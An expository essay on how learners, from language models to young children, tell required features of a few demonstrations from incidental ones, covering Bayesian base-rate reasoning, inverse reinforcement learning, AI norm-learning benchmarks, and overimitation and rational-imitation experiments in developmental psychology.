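# Telling Required from Incidental Features When Learning Behavior from a Few Demonstrations

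## The problem of telling what a demonstration requires

A demonstration is an example of behavior that a learner uses to work out how to behave. For example, a child may watch a parent lay the table, or a language model may receive a prompt containing a few sample answers. In both cases, the learner sees more than it needs. The teacher would insist on some features, others merely help get the task done, and the rest are accidental, but nothing marks which are which. *DITTO* (Heppert, Argus and colleagues, 2024), a paper on teaching a robot arm from a single video, describes the same problem in robotics, where it is hard to separate the geometric regularities that define a task from coincidental ones when there are only one or a few demonstrations.

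Suppose a shop sets up an AI assistant to answer its email, and the manager shows it three example replies. In each case, the customer asks for a refund on something bought more than 30 days ago, and the shop refuses. Each reply also greets the customer by first name, runs under 100 words and mentions the weather. To write a fourth reply, the assistant has to work out which of these features are required and which are incidental.

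### Three kinds of feature

The manager could answer at once. Refusing late refunds is company policy and using first names is house style, so a reply that broke with either would be corrected. Both are *normative features*, meaning the teacher or community would count omitting or changing them as a mistake, whether or not they help reach the goal. The refund policy protects the shop's money, but using first names is normative even if it benefits no one.

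The manager keeps replies short because customers stop reading long ones, but would accept a 140-word reply that worked equally well. Brevity is therefore an *instrumental feature*, one that matters only because it helps achieve the goal. All three replies mention the weather because it rained that week. This is an *incidental feature*, one that could have been different without making the replies wrong or less effective.

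Most features can be classified by asking whether the teacher would object if they were changed. For instrumental features, the question is whether the teacher would object even if the goal were still reached. The manager may well complain about a long email that a customer misread, but the complaint is about the misreading.

The test follows the way psychologists separate norms from habits. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, distinguish them by their social consequences. People approve of those who conform to a norm and disapprove of those who don't, while breaking a mere regularity brings no such disapproval. They showed 11-month-olds cartoons in which two characters performed the same action and a third either matched them or did something else. The infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when the pair shunned a character who had conformed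 or welcomed one who had not. Looking times showed no such pattern, so the finding rests on the pupils alone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and defines an action as normative just when a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it.

This is also why the three replies alone cannot show which features are required. A manager at another shop might insist on a friendly word about the weather, set a hard limit of 100 words, and not care how anyone greets the customer. That manager could have written exactly the same three emails. The two managers would differ only in how they would react to replies that nobody has written yet. Even the refund policy is less clear than it looks, since three refusals also fit a shop that never gives refunds. Examples like these, which fit two or more rules equally well, are *underspecified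 demonstrations*. A learner can choose between the rules only with help from outside the examples: a correction, a stated reason, or some prior idea of what shops tend to require and how emails tend to look.

### What three matching examples are worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine that outside knowledge with the examples. For a single feature, such as the first-name greeting, the two hypotheses are that a rule requires it and that no rule does. The *prior* is the learner's belief in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is the belief afterward. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the simplest form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of the two hypotheses equal their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods.

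If a rule requires the greeting, it appears every time, so the likelihood of seeing it in all the examples is 1. If no rule requires it, it still turns up at some base rate *q*, because plenty of people greet by first name anyway. The chance that *n* independent examples all contain it is then *q* multiplied by itself *n* times. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives

posterior odds of a rule = prior odds × (1/*q*)^*n*

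Suppose the learner starts with a 0.1 probability that the shop has such a rule, or odds of 1 to 9. If half of all business emails use first names, three examples multiply the odds by 8. The odds are then 8 to 9, a probability of about 0.47, so the learner still can't tell whether the rule exists. If only one email in ten uses first names, the same three examples multiply the odds by 1,000, and the probability rises to about 0.99. The table shows the posterior for other cases with the same prior.

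| Base rate *q* | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) ran this kind of update on 513,906 sequences of events between governments, comparing each of 1,640 candidate norms with the hypothesis that there was no norm. They started every candidate at even odds, which is harmless for ranking norms against one another, but a learner deciding whether to obey a norm needs a realistic prior.

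The same arithmetic applies to guessing a category from its members. If a computer program prints 2, 16 and 4, it could be printing even numbers or powers of two. Up to 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so each number printed is about seven times as likely under the narrower hypothesis, and all three together are about 364 times as likely. People do lean toward the narrower hypothesis. Three powers of two in a row would be what researchers call a suspicious coincidence if the program could print any even number. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found no strong sign of this leaning in five language models, including GPT-4o, when they simply asked the question. When the prompt also listed properties of each number (even, a perfect square, a power of two), the models moved toward the narrower answer, and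 GPT-4o came close to matching people. These models are now old, but the result fits the formula, which can compare only rules that the learner has thought of.

The formula can also give a wrong answer, as it does for the weather in the first shop's emails. Perhaps one in ten business emails mentions the weather, so with a prior of 0.1, three mentions in three examples make a weather rule about 99% probable. Both inputs are wrong. A prior of 0.1 is far too high for a rule about small talk, and with a prior of 0.001 the posterior is only about 0.5. The more interesting mistake is setting the base rate *q* to 0.1, which treats the three emails as independent draws from business emails in general, when one manager wrote all of them in the same wet week. If eight in ten of that manager's emails mentioned the rain that week, *q* is 0.8, and three examples raise the probability from 0.1 to only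 about 0.18. The correct base rate is the rate under the conditions in which the teacher produced the examples, and the learner seldom knows those conditions.

### Why a few examples throw up so many patterns

An email has many features besides its greeting. Suppose 20 of them are incidental and each takes one of two forms, as if by coin flip, such as "Best" or "Regards", or an exclamation mark or none. The chance that a given feature is the same in all three emails is one in four, because the second and third must each match the first. So about five of the 20 will be constant by luck, and the chance that none will be is about 0.3%. A learner that treats every constant feature as required would learn about five baseless rules from three emails.

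The probability of a coincidental match is one in four here, rather than the one in eight used in the earlier calculation with *q* at 0.5, because that calculation concerned a value fixed in advance, the first-name greeting. Here either value counts, since a learner would find three uses of "Regards" as striking as three of "Best". If the prior of 0.1 is split equally between a rule requiring "Best" and a rule requiring "Regards", three matching examples bring the posterior for the matching rule to about 0.31 instead of 0.47.

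Each additional example halves the expected number of coincidental features that all the examples share. With one email, all 20 features are constant. With two, the expected number is ten, and it takes six emails to bring it below one. A well-chosen example can rule out a coincidence faster. If a rule says that a feature always appears, a single example reply without that feature has zero likelihood under the rule, which eliminates the rule. One reply written in sunshine is therefore more useful for ruling out rain as a requirement than ten written in the rain. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for users of its Claude models, recommends examples varied enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns.

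That kind of variety depends on a teacher who thinks about the learner. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, point out that a teacher can convey intent by choosing which examples to show and how to present them, and a learner who knows that someone chose the examples to teach can infer more from them than one who has only watched someone work.

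### The same problem in terms of reward

Researchers who build artificial agents often frame the question in terms of a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. They assume that the agent is trying to collect as much reward as it can. Ordinarily a designer writes the reward function and the agent works out how to behave. An *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) method instead infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it.

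A reward function that gives ten points for refusing a late refund and two for using the customer's first name would explain the shop manager's three emails. So would one that also gives a point for mentioning rain. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy, where the observed behavior is optimal under a large set of different reward functions, and treats it as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning. Longer observation alone does not solve it, since Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward function stays undetermined even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behavior. For one mathematically convenient class of problems, they resolve this by using demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, similar to adding the sunny-day email.

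### Two ways to get it wrong

A learner has a *false rule* when it treats an incidental feature as required, and a *missed rule* when it treats a required feature as optional. For example, a false rule leads the shop's assistant to commiserate about the rain with a customer in a heat wave, and a missed rule leads it to pay a refund on day 45.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each error. They put a small language model, the newcomer, into a discussion of hard multiple-choice questions with two other models that followed a hidden convention, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol in every message. If the newcomer's message lacked the symbol, the others answered "No response." and withheld their reasoning. Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the convention, and their accuracy stayed below 30%.

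To lead newcomers to infer false rules, the researchers gave individual members of the group quirks that nobody enforced. One newcomer, which had an added module that wrote down the rule it inferred, concluded that every message needed the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", although only the lightning bolt was compulsory. The researchers then made the quirks take up more space, for instance by having members open each answer with a fourteen-line sonnet, and capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words. A newcomer that copies the sonnet has little room left for the answer or the real convention. Accuracy and compliance both dropped steeply for nearly all the models and modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used to run the module.

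Young children similarly copy actions that visibly contribute nothing to the outcome, which psychologists call *overimitation*. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds even held other people to rules that no adult had indicated through words or actions.

The models in *Reading the Room* were mostly small, and larger ones are better at telling required features from incidental ones. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated community, such as a café drawn on a grid, where a newcomer had 200 steps to discover an arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A red X marked anyone who broke the rule. In one test, the researchers gave all the other characters a harmless habit that nobody punished. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the rule. Its score stayed perfect on six of the eight rules but fell on the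 other two, both about forbidden doors. In one of those, it took the others' habitual pauses as evidence of a queueing system.

Even so, false rules were common. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, reached 95.7% of its goals but completed only 55.3% of test episodes without a violation, and 43% of the rules in its final written beliefs had no basis in any real rule. A model can keep a superfluous rule for a long time because the rule does no harm until it interferes with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol believed for dozens of steps that nobody may come within six squares of a member of another group, even though other characters made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty. It gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself.

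In general, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after watching others comply. The shop's assistant has only the last kind of evidence, which is three replies that the manager approves of. But the models seldom had trouble obeying a rule they knew. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its rate of full success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%.

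The manager could therefore save everyone trouble by writing the rules down, as Anthropic's guide suggests by comparing Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the workplace's norms. But people often teach by example because they have never put their rules into words, even for themselves. The manager, for example, may not realize that the shop has a rule about first names until someone sends a reply that begins "Dear Customer".

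## Children who copy useless steps from a puzzle box

A young child watching an adult open an unfamiliar box faces much the same problem as the shop's email assistant. The adult takes several steps, a prize comes out, and the child has to decide which steps to repeat. Psychologists have run this experiment dozens of times, usually with at least one step that visibly does nothing, and most children repeat the useless step too. They may believe that it helps, want to be like the adult, or think that this is how people should open such a box, though they have learned a false rule only in the last case.

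### Opaque and transparent boxes

This line of research began with *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), which used two plastic boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. In each box, a hole in the front, behind a small door, opened into a tube with a reward at the bottom. A second hole, in the top, lay behind a bolt and led nowhere. The demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and poked the rod into the top hole, where it struck a barrier. She then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and drew out the reward. Her actions on the top of the box were useless, but observers could see this only when the box was transparent.

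The learners were 12 wild-born chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary on an island in Lake Victoria, and 16 children, aged three and four, at nurseries in Scotland. The reward was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. Each learner watched three demonstrations before the first try and one more before each of the next two, then repeated this with the other box. Half of them started with the opaque box. Horner and Whiten measured the share of rod insertions into either hole that went into the top one. The table gives the median for each group.

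| Learners and order of boxes | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless step, then nearly stopped once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box mostly ignored the useless hole from the start and kept ignoring it when the box was opaque, presumably because they now knew how it worked. The children made about 75% of their pokes into the useless hole, or three for every one into the useful hole, whichever box they had.

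The chimpanzees could copy. Those that had seen the demonstrator lift the door usually lifted it themselves, and those that had seen her slide it more often slid it. They also understood enough mechanics to recognize what the barrier did. In a separate test with two rakes, they usually pulled the one that would touch the food, and in another they usually avoided the rake that a clear panel blocked.

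The children copied the useless steps even when the demonstrator was out of the room, which suggests that they were not just trying to please her. In a pilot study, children had told her that they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main experiment, she therefore told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, explained that she would not be able to see, and left the room. A hidden camera showed that the children typically put the bolt and the door back in place before calling her in.

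The groups were very small, with six chimpanzees or eight children in each row of the table, but the main contrast has held up. In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018 and report that the few later experiments with apes agree with the original. Copying everything on the opaque box was sensible, because its works were hidden and the learners could not see that any step was useless. For that reason, as the reviewers point out, it does not count as overimitation for either species.

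Horner and Whiten suggest that the children ignored what they could see because of how the demonstrator behaved. In an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a useless action when the demonstrator said "Oops" straight after it. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, the demonstrator performed the useless actions three times before the child's first turn, on purpose and without comment. Children who assume that adults have reasons for what they do would take this as evidence that the actions matter, but they wouldn't learn from it how the actions matter.

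### Children warned about silly steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that the children had come to believe that the useless steps worked. To test this, they tried to make copying as unattractive as possible. They first trained 63 children between three and five to spot unnecessary actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of transparent household containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked which actions he'd had to do and which were just silly, and he praised right answers. He tested the children on two items at the end, and 76% of the older children and 41% of those under four got both right.

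He then brought out a new object with a toy turtle inside and got the turtle out using both useful and useless actions. He told the child to retrieve the turtle in any way they liked, and left the room. The three objects used were largely transparent, and each child tried two. Another 62 children had the same training but never saw the adult open the objects. Few of them touched the useless mechanisms, so the objects were not too hard to understand.

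On an object called the Puzzle Box, the odds that a child would operate the useless mechanism were 147 times as high after watching the adult as without watching. On the other two objects, the Cage and the Dome, they were about 22 and 5 times as high. Children who had done best in the training copied as often as the rest.

The children were not copying blindly, though, because some found an easier way to do a step they could have skipped. The useless step on the Cage was to turn a metal basket, and some children saw the adult do this with an awkwardly placed handle. Of those who went on to turn the basket themselves, 78% found an easier grip.

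Lyons and colleagues also tested whether children copied only because they thought it was part of the game. They told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. The experimenter then pretended to worry that an assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back for the next participant, and asked the child to check while he rushed about. Copying fell significantly on the Puzzle Box but not on the Cage or the Dome. Even on the Puzzle Box, children still operated the useless mechanism four times as often as those who had never seen the adult do it.

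Next, the experimenter warned 29 new children, "I might do something that's silly and extra, just like the feather," and told them to leave out anything like that. He repeated the instruction before he left the room. Lyons and colleagues again found no significant drop in copying. This evidence is limited because each child tried only one of two objects, and a comparison with about 15 children per object would detect only a large effect. Still, a clear instruction from the adult they were copying should have had a large effect if the children were only trying to do what he wanted.

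In their last experiment, Lyons and colleagues found a limit to this copying. An adult performed a useless action on one half of a new object, the Igloo, and a useful action on the other half. Some of the 29 children saw the halves joined by a connector, and the others saw them standing apart. The odds of copying the useless action were about five times as high with the connector. Without it, children performed the action no more often than a comparison group who hadn't watched the adult. Even infants are surprised when one object seems to move another without touching it, so a gap between the halves should rule out a mechanical reason for the useless action. Lyons and colleagues reasoned that the gap shouldn't have mattered if children copied out of sociability or habit.

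They concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as causes of the result. This is usually a good way to learn, because many tools have hidden workings, but it misleads children when an experimenter adds pointless steps.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

By this point psychologists had three explanations for the same behavior. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate*, describe them in terms of how a child divides up what the adult did. Suppose the adult taps the box, then opens its door, and a reward comes out.

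On the causal explanation, which Lyons and colleagues favor, the child thinks the tap helps to get the reward. On the affiliation explanation, the child sees that the tap does nothing and copies it anyway, to please the adult or to be like her. On the convention explanation, the child also sees that the tap has no mechanical effect, but thinks tapping and opening are parts of a single activity that has a proper form. Keupp and colleagues compare this to soccer, where carrying the ball into the goal by hand would get it over the line but wouldn't count as playing soccer.

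The tap falls into a different category under each explanation. A child with a mistaken causal belief treats an incidental step as instrumental. A child who copies to build a social bond has made no mistake about the step. A child who sees a convention treats the step as normative, and if no such convention exists, the child has learned a false rule.

All three explanations predict that the child will tap the box, so more experiments on copying alone could not show which is correct. They make different predictions about what happens when someone else gets the reward without tapping.

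| Explanation | After seeing the task succeed without the step | When another player skips the step and succeeds | When asked only for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | Stops copying | No objection | Copies as before |
| Wish to affiliate | Keeps copying | No obvious reason to object | Depends on what would please the adult |
| Part of a convention | Keeps copying | Objects, if the other player is supposed to be doing the whole activity | Copies less |

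A child who thought the tap was mechanically necessary might well object before the reward comes out, to warn the other player, but a warning has no point once the reward is out. A child who wants to be like the adult has no obvious reason to care whether a third person is like the adult too.

### A puppet that leaves out the step

Keupp and colleagues ran this test with 95 children, about half of them three years old and half five. In one of the three games, an experimenter turned a clock hand on a small box and then lifted some barriers on a separate apparatus, not connected to the box, so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell.

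Half of the children first saw how the bell worked. The experimenter then said she would show them something else, called "daxing", and performed the whole sequence, which drew attention to the method. For the other half, she said only that she was going to ring the bells and performed exactly the same sequence, which drew attention to the goal. Each child then had a turn. A puppet that had been away during the demonstration came back and played twice, once with the clock hand and once without it. The bell rang both times. The child then had another turn.

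Every child copied a useless step at least once on their first turns, and the framing made no significant difference. Copying fell somewhat after the puppet had shown that the step was unnecessary, which might mean that a few children had been mistaken about what made the bell ring. But 94 of the 95 children still copied at least once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they copied because they thought the bell wouldn't ring otherwise.

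When the puppet skipped the useless step, children clearly protested on 29% of its turns, and about half of the children did so at least once. When it performed the step, they hardly ever protested. Of the clear protests, 84% used the language of obligation, as in "No, you must do it like this", and the rest were commands to perform the missing step. Children kept objecting even after the bell rang, which showed that the puppet had succeeded.

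They also protested more when the game was called daxing than when it was called ringing the bells. The framing had a modest effect, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in protest overall and 6% for protests after the bell had rung. The sequence of actions was the same for both groups, so the difference must come from how the experimenter introduced the game.

The experimenter also asked whether the puppet had played correctly. Under both framings, five-year-olds called the omission wrong and the full version right more often than chance. Three-year-olds showed no reliable pattern and mostly answered "correct" to everything. They protested at the right moments, so they may have found the question difficult, but those protests are the only evidence for the younger group.

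Some children protested even when the experimenter had talked only about ringing bells. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children had inferred a norm too quickly, a tendency they call "promiscuous normativity". The phrase adapts "promiscuous teleology", a name for young children's habit of seeing purposes everywhere.

In 2016 Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello used the same phrase in the subtitle of *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, the study in which three-year-olds enforced rules that no adult had indicated. These children had less to go on than those shown daxing, who saw the whole sequence twice and heard a special name for it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) also describes three-year-olds who, after seeing an adult use an object just once, protest when someone uses it wrongly.

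Suppose there are ten things a person might do with a strange object, all equally likely if there is no rule. A learner thinks there is a 10% chance that some rule requires one of them, but has no idea which, so each possible rule has a 1% chance. After seeing the adult do one of the ten, the learner should still put the chance of a rule at 10%. The other nine rules are ruled out, and the remaining one rises from 1% to 10% because the action is ten times as likely under that rule as if there is no rule. The action shows what the rule would be if there is one, but gives no reason to think there is one. Children who infer a rule from a single action must therefore have expected one already, or have read something into the adult's manner.

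### Whether the child is daxing or looking for a puzzle piece

If children regard the useless step as part of an activity, they should drop it when they are doing something else. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Over-imitation is not automatic* with tasks such as completing a jigsaw. The experimenter first warned the children that she would sometimes do "extra and silly" things, and practiced with them on other containers. In the jigsaw task, she put two loose pieces in place and then "daxed", which meant removing a strip of Velcro from a transparent cup, a useless step, and turning the cup over to get a third piece.

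The first study tested 32 preschoolers with an average age of four and a half. They performed the useless action on 74% of trials when the experimenter asked them to dax, but on only 29% when she asked them to get a puzzle piece. Of the 29 children with complete data, 16 never performed it when asked to get a puzzle piece. The children had never seen anyone open a cup without the useless action, so they had to work out that they could leave it out. Six of the 17 times that they kept it in, they explained that they were daxing.

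These children seem to have learned both a way to get the piece and a longer activity that included it, and to have chosen between them based on what the experimenter asked for. If they had automatically come to see the useless action as a cause of getting the piece, they would have copied it under either instruction.

In the second study, with 30 other children, a puppet skipped the useless action. Seven of 15 children protested at least once when the puppet had said it was going to dax, compared with two of 15 when it had said it was not going to dax but was going to collect a puzzle piece. Counting only protests after the puppet had succeeded, the numbers were six and one. A difference of five children is weak evidence for a theory, but it is in the same direction as the earlier result and the children's own behavior in the first study.

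Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Keupp and others in 2016, in which performing the useless step made the experimenter lose something valuable. Children copied the step less often, whether she had presented the sequence as a convention or as a way to get a result. Their criticism of the puppet also changed, since performing the step now harmed someone. A rule against harming people can evidently outweigh a rule about how to play a game, as it does for adults.

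### Copying with no teacher in sight

All these experiments share a weakness. A friendly adult sits a child down with an odd toy and does something strange, so the child may reasonably assume they are meant to copy it. Hoehl and colleagues suspect that such playful settings produce more overimitation than everyday life does.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, studied copying without an experimenter or a game. They put a puzzle box in a public science area at Edinburgh Zoo, where it looked like another exhibit. As visitors approached, a member of the research team posing as a visitor used both useful and useless actions to get a reward out of the box. Nobody taught the visitors anything or told them that they were in an experiment. Most of the children and most of the adults copied all of the useless actions.

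This shows that overimitation does not require a lesson. It also makes the purely causal explanation less plausible, unless adults too easily misjudge how a transparent box works. But a zoo is a public place, and someone who has just watched a stranger use an exhibit may think visitors are supposed to use it that way.

Other studies have tried to give children more privacy, with conflicting results. Lyons and colleagues found that children mostly kept copying after the experiment had supposedly ended. McGuigan and Robertson tried something similar in 2015 with children of about the same age. According to Hoehl and colleagues, most of these children copied the useless steps during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once they thought it was over. Children also copy more faithfully after seeing several people use the same method. If some of that copying stops when the others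 are no longer watching, the children may be conforming for show, without believing that the step is either necessary or required.

Who is in the room can also affect whether children copy useless steps. Nielsen and Blank (2011) had two adults open a box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children tended to copy the adult who had stayed. This is strong support for affiliation, since the children had seen that both methods worked.

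Even when alone, children do not always take the short way. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and others, five-year-olds learned a long method from a friendly adult and then saw a second adult use a shorter one. When their turn came, with no one else present, they switched to the short method if the second adult had talked to them. They kept to the long one if she had ignored them, although they had just watched her succeed without the extra steps. They may have taken the friendly adult's method as the proper way to do it and the shortcut as the second adult's personal choice.

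### Older children copy more

Overimitation on the standard puzzle box increases with age, even as children learn more about how things work. Hoehl and colleagues report that children of 23 months copy almost none of the useless steps, that copying rises steeply by preschool age, and that adults copy nearly all of them. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, a 2025 study, similarly reports that overimitation appears between 18 months and three years and increases into adulthood.

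Older children also copy useless steps on familiar objects. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that required little causal reasoning. Copying was common and increased with age. Hoehl and colleagues note in their review that children who had copied a useless action were also more likely to call it silly afterward, which suggests they knew it was unnecessary.

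In at least one exception, five-year-olds copy fewer useless steps than three-year-olds do when the steps come in the middle of a familiar routine, such as making a sandwich. Freier and others, who found this, think the younger children were losing track of how each step related to the goal. If so, some apparent overimitation in young children comes from trouble with planning rather than from a theory about causes or conventions.

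Culture also affects when children begin to overimitate. Psychologists have found overimitation among children in South African Bushman communities, among Aboriginal children in Australia, and in Japan and Vanuatu. But Berl and Hewlett (2015) found hardly any in four- to seven-year-olds among the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people in the Central African Republic. Children of the same age from another group, the Ngandu, copied much more. Aka adults copied as much as adults in Western samples, so Aka children evidently acquire the habit later. One proposal is that overimitation develops differently in more egalitarian societies, where parents raise children differently.

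Clegg and Legare compared children in Vanuatu and the United States. Children in both places copied at high rates when an adult presented the actions as a convention. When the adult presented them as a way to get something done, the children from Vanuatu copied more than the Americans. Parents in Vanuatu were also more likely to see a child who conforms as intelligent and well behaved. The difference in copying looks like a difference in priors. A child has more reason to suppose that how something is done matters if adults expect conformity in practical tasks too.

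### Which explanations have survived

The automatic causal explanation, taken alone, fits the evidence least well. It cannot easily account for children who keep copying a step after seeing that it is unnecessary, or who drop the step when an adult describes the task differently. It is also hard to reconcile with experiments by Nielsen and others in which children copied a useless action that the adult performed after reaching the goal, when it could hardly have caused the result.

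But causal knowledge does limit what children copy, as the two halves of the Igloo showed. In Hoehl's experiment, children who were alone copied actions performed on the reward box more often than gestures such as clapping. When Schleihauf and others first showed five-year-olds the efficient way to open a box, the children left out the useless actions. After a later demonstration that included those actions, they performed them only at the same low rate as children who had seen no demonstration.

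Hoehl and colleagues think social pressure led the children who watched daxing to turn a clock hand that touched nothing. The children with the Igloo were alone and had just been praised for spotting silly steps. In the daxing study, the experimenter had presented the activity with some ceremony and stayed in the room, although her back was turned. On their account, children in these experiments normally want to follow whatever norms they think apply and to get on with the adult, so they copy more of the steps that cannot work when the pressure is stronger. They leave more of those steps out when the pressure is low and the situation encourages them to learn how to get the reward.

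The findings on affiliation are mixed. A wish to be like the adult explains well why some children match their method to whoever is present. It does not explain why they would scold a puppet, unless they also think everyone should be like the adult, which is already a norm. Keupp and colleagues admit that their 2015 experiments cannot conclusively distinguish affiliation from convention, because a child who wants to please an adult will also attend to whether the adult asked for daxing or for a puzzle piece.

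Research on autistic children, who often find social cues harder to read, is also inconclusive. One study found that autistic preschoolers copied fewer useless actions than other children and were less likely to look at the demonstrator's face when she did something odd, but two earlier studies found no difference in copying.

A later experiment suggests that the motives may affect copying at different points. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first. Once they knew there was more than one way to do the task, they preferred the kind adult's way. Liking the adult therefore seems to matter most when a child knows of alternatives, and the initial copying needs another explanation.

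The best-supported account combines these explanations, using each for a different part of the behavior. Children start by assuming that a deliberate demonstration contains something worth copying. Their knowledge of mechanics can weaken that assumption, especially if nobody is pressing them to copy. They judge whether the method itself matters from how the adult introduces the task. When they have seen two methods, their feelings about the people involved help them choose.

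Children may copy a useless step without knowing why. When Kenward and others asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform a useless action, many said they didn't know, though they could easily explain the useful one. Such a child may be sure that the step should be done without having decided whether it helps produce the result or is a custom. Cultural evolution theorists consider this an advantage, since many customs have no purpose that a child could discover by practice.

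### What protest adds

In the 2013 study, children copied about equally often whether the game was called daxing or ringing the bells. Their reactions to the puppet showed that the two groups had learned different things, which their copying alone would not have revealed.

*The emergence of human prosociality* (2014), a review of how children come to care about others and about norms, explains why enforcing a norm is better evidence of commitment to it than following it. People may follow a norm only to avoid trouble, but someone who corrects another person with nothing personally at stake is treating the norm as binding on both of them. The children watching the puppet had already taken their own turn, and they gained nothing if the puppet turned a clock hand.

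If a child objects even after the puppet has rung the bell, the child must be treating the step as normative and not just as a way to ring the bell.

A child's silence is harder to interpret than a protest. About half of the children in the 2013 study never clearly protested, but they may have thought the step was optional, been shy, or not wanted to argue with a puppet. In the 2015 study, children who copied more were no more likely to protest. That study may have missed a link, though, because each group had only 15 children and copying varied little, occurring on 85% of trials.

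A child's protest also doesn't show that the child is right. The experimenter had invented daxing, and her demonstration was the only evidence of what it involved, so a child who insisted on turning the clock hand could reasonably claim to be following the rules. With the bells, the only activity she had mentioned was making them ring, so a child who told the puppet that it must turn the clock hand first had mistaken an incidental step for a rule that applied to everyone.

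## A musical toy and a Bayesian model of which steps to copy

Most of the puzzle-box experiments were designed to find out why children copy useless steps. Researchers have also studied how a child could work out which steps are useful, treating copying as a guess based on evidence. This work began with lamp experiments on infants.

### A lamp switched on with the forehead

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff switched on a light box in front of 14-month-olds by touching it with his forehead. A week later about two-thirds of them also used their foreheads, although a hand would have been easier. None of the infants who hadn't watched him did this.

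Gergely, Bekkering and Király repeated the experiment in 2002 with 27 infants. The demonstrator pretended to be cold. For one group, she hung a blanket loosely over her shoulders and rested her hands on the table. For the other, she held the blanket closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead. Of the infants who saw her with her hands free, 69% copied the head touch, compared with 21% of those who saw her with her hands occupied.

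The researchers called this "rational imitation". The proposed reasoning resembles the base-rate calculation for the shop's emails. A woman holding a blanket would use her head whether or not doing so had any advantage, so the movement is no evidence about the lamp. If her hands were free, she would rarely use her head without a reason, so the same movement is good evidence that she had one. If infants reason like this, they can dismiss a feature as incidental after a single demonstration, because they can see what caused it.

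Király and Gergely, two of the three researchers, later pointed out with Csibra in *Beyond rational imitation* that this explanation could not fail. Infants counted as rational under it if they did not copy the head touch, because the touch was inefficient, and also if they did, because they assumed the adult had a reason for it. The infants also had free hands and knew that hands worked. In the new experiments, every infant lit the lamp by hand first, and some then leaned forward and tried using their heads.

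Their new explanation is that infants treat the demonstration as a lesson when the adult makes eye contact and calls them by name. They learn that touching the lamp lights it and, if the adult's hands were free, that one should touch it with the head. Király and colleagues tested this with 69 infants. When the adult addressed the infant, they found the usual difference between free and occupied hands. When she ignored the infant and lit the lamp two meters away, they found no reliable difference, although the infants had watched for about as long.

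Of the 28 infants who used their heads, only three touched the lamp with the forehead, while others used the mouth, nose or cheek. This fits the idea that they had learned "use your head" rather than a particular movement. But the word "ought" goes beyond the evidence, because nobody tested whether the infants would object to someone using a hand, and all of them had just used their own hands.

Other psychologists doubt that the infants were reasoning about the adult at all. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket drew attention away from her head. They first reproduced the original result, in which 71% of infants copied her when her hands were free and 29% did when they were occupied. In another group, the demonstrator was already wrapped up during the five-minute warm-up,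 when she played with each infant by kicking a ball. These infants were used to the blanket by the time she lit the lamp, and 73% copied her although her hands were occupied. The rational account predicts the opposite, since these infants had had longer to notice that she couldn't use her hands.

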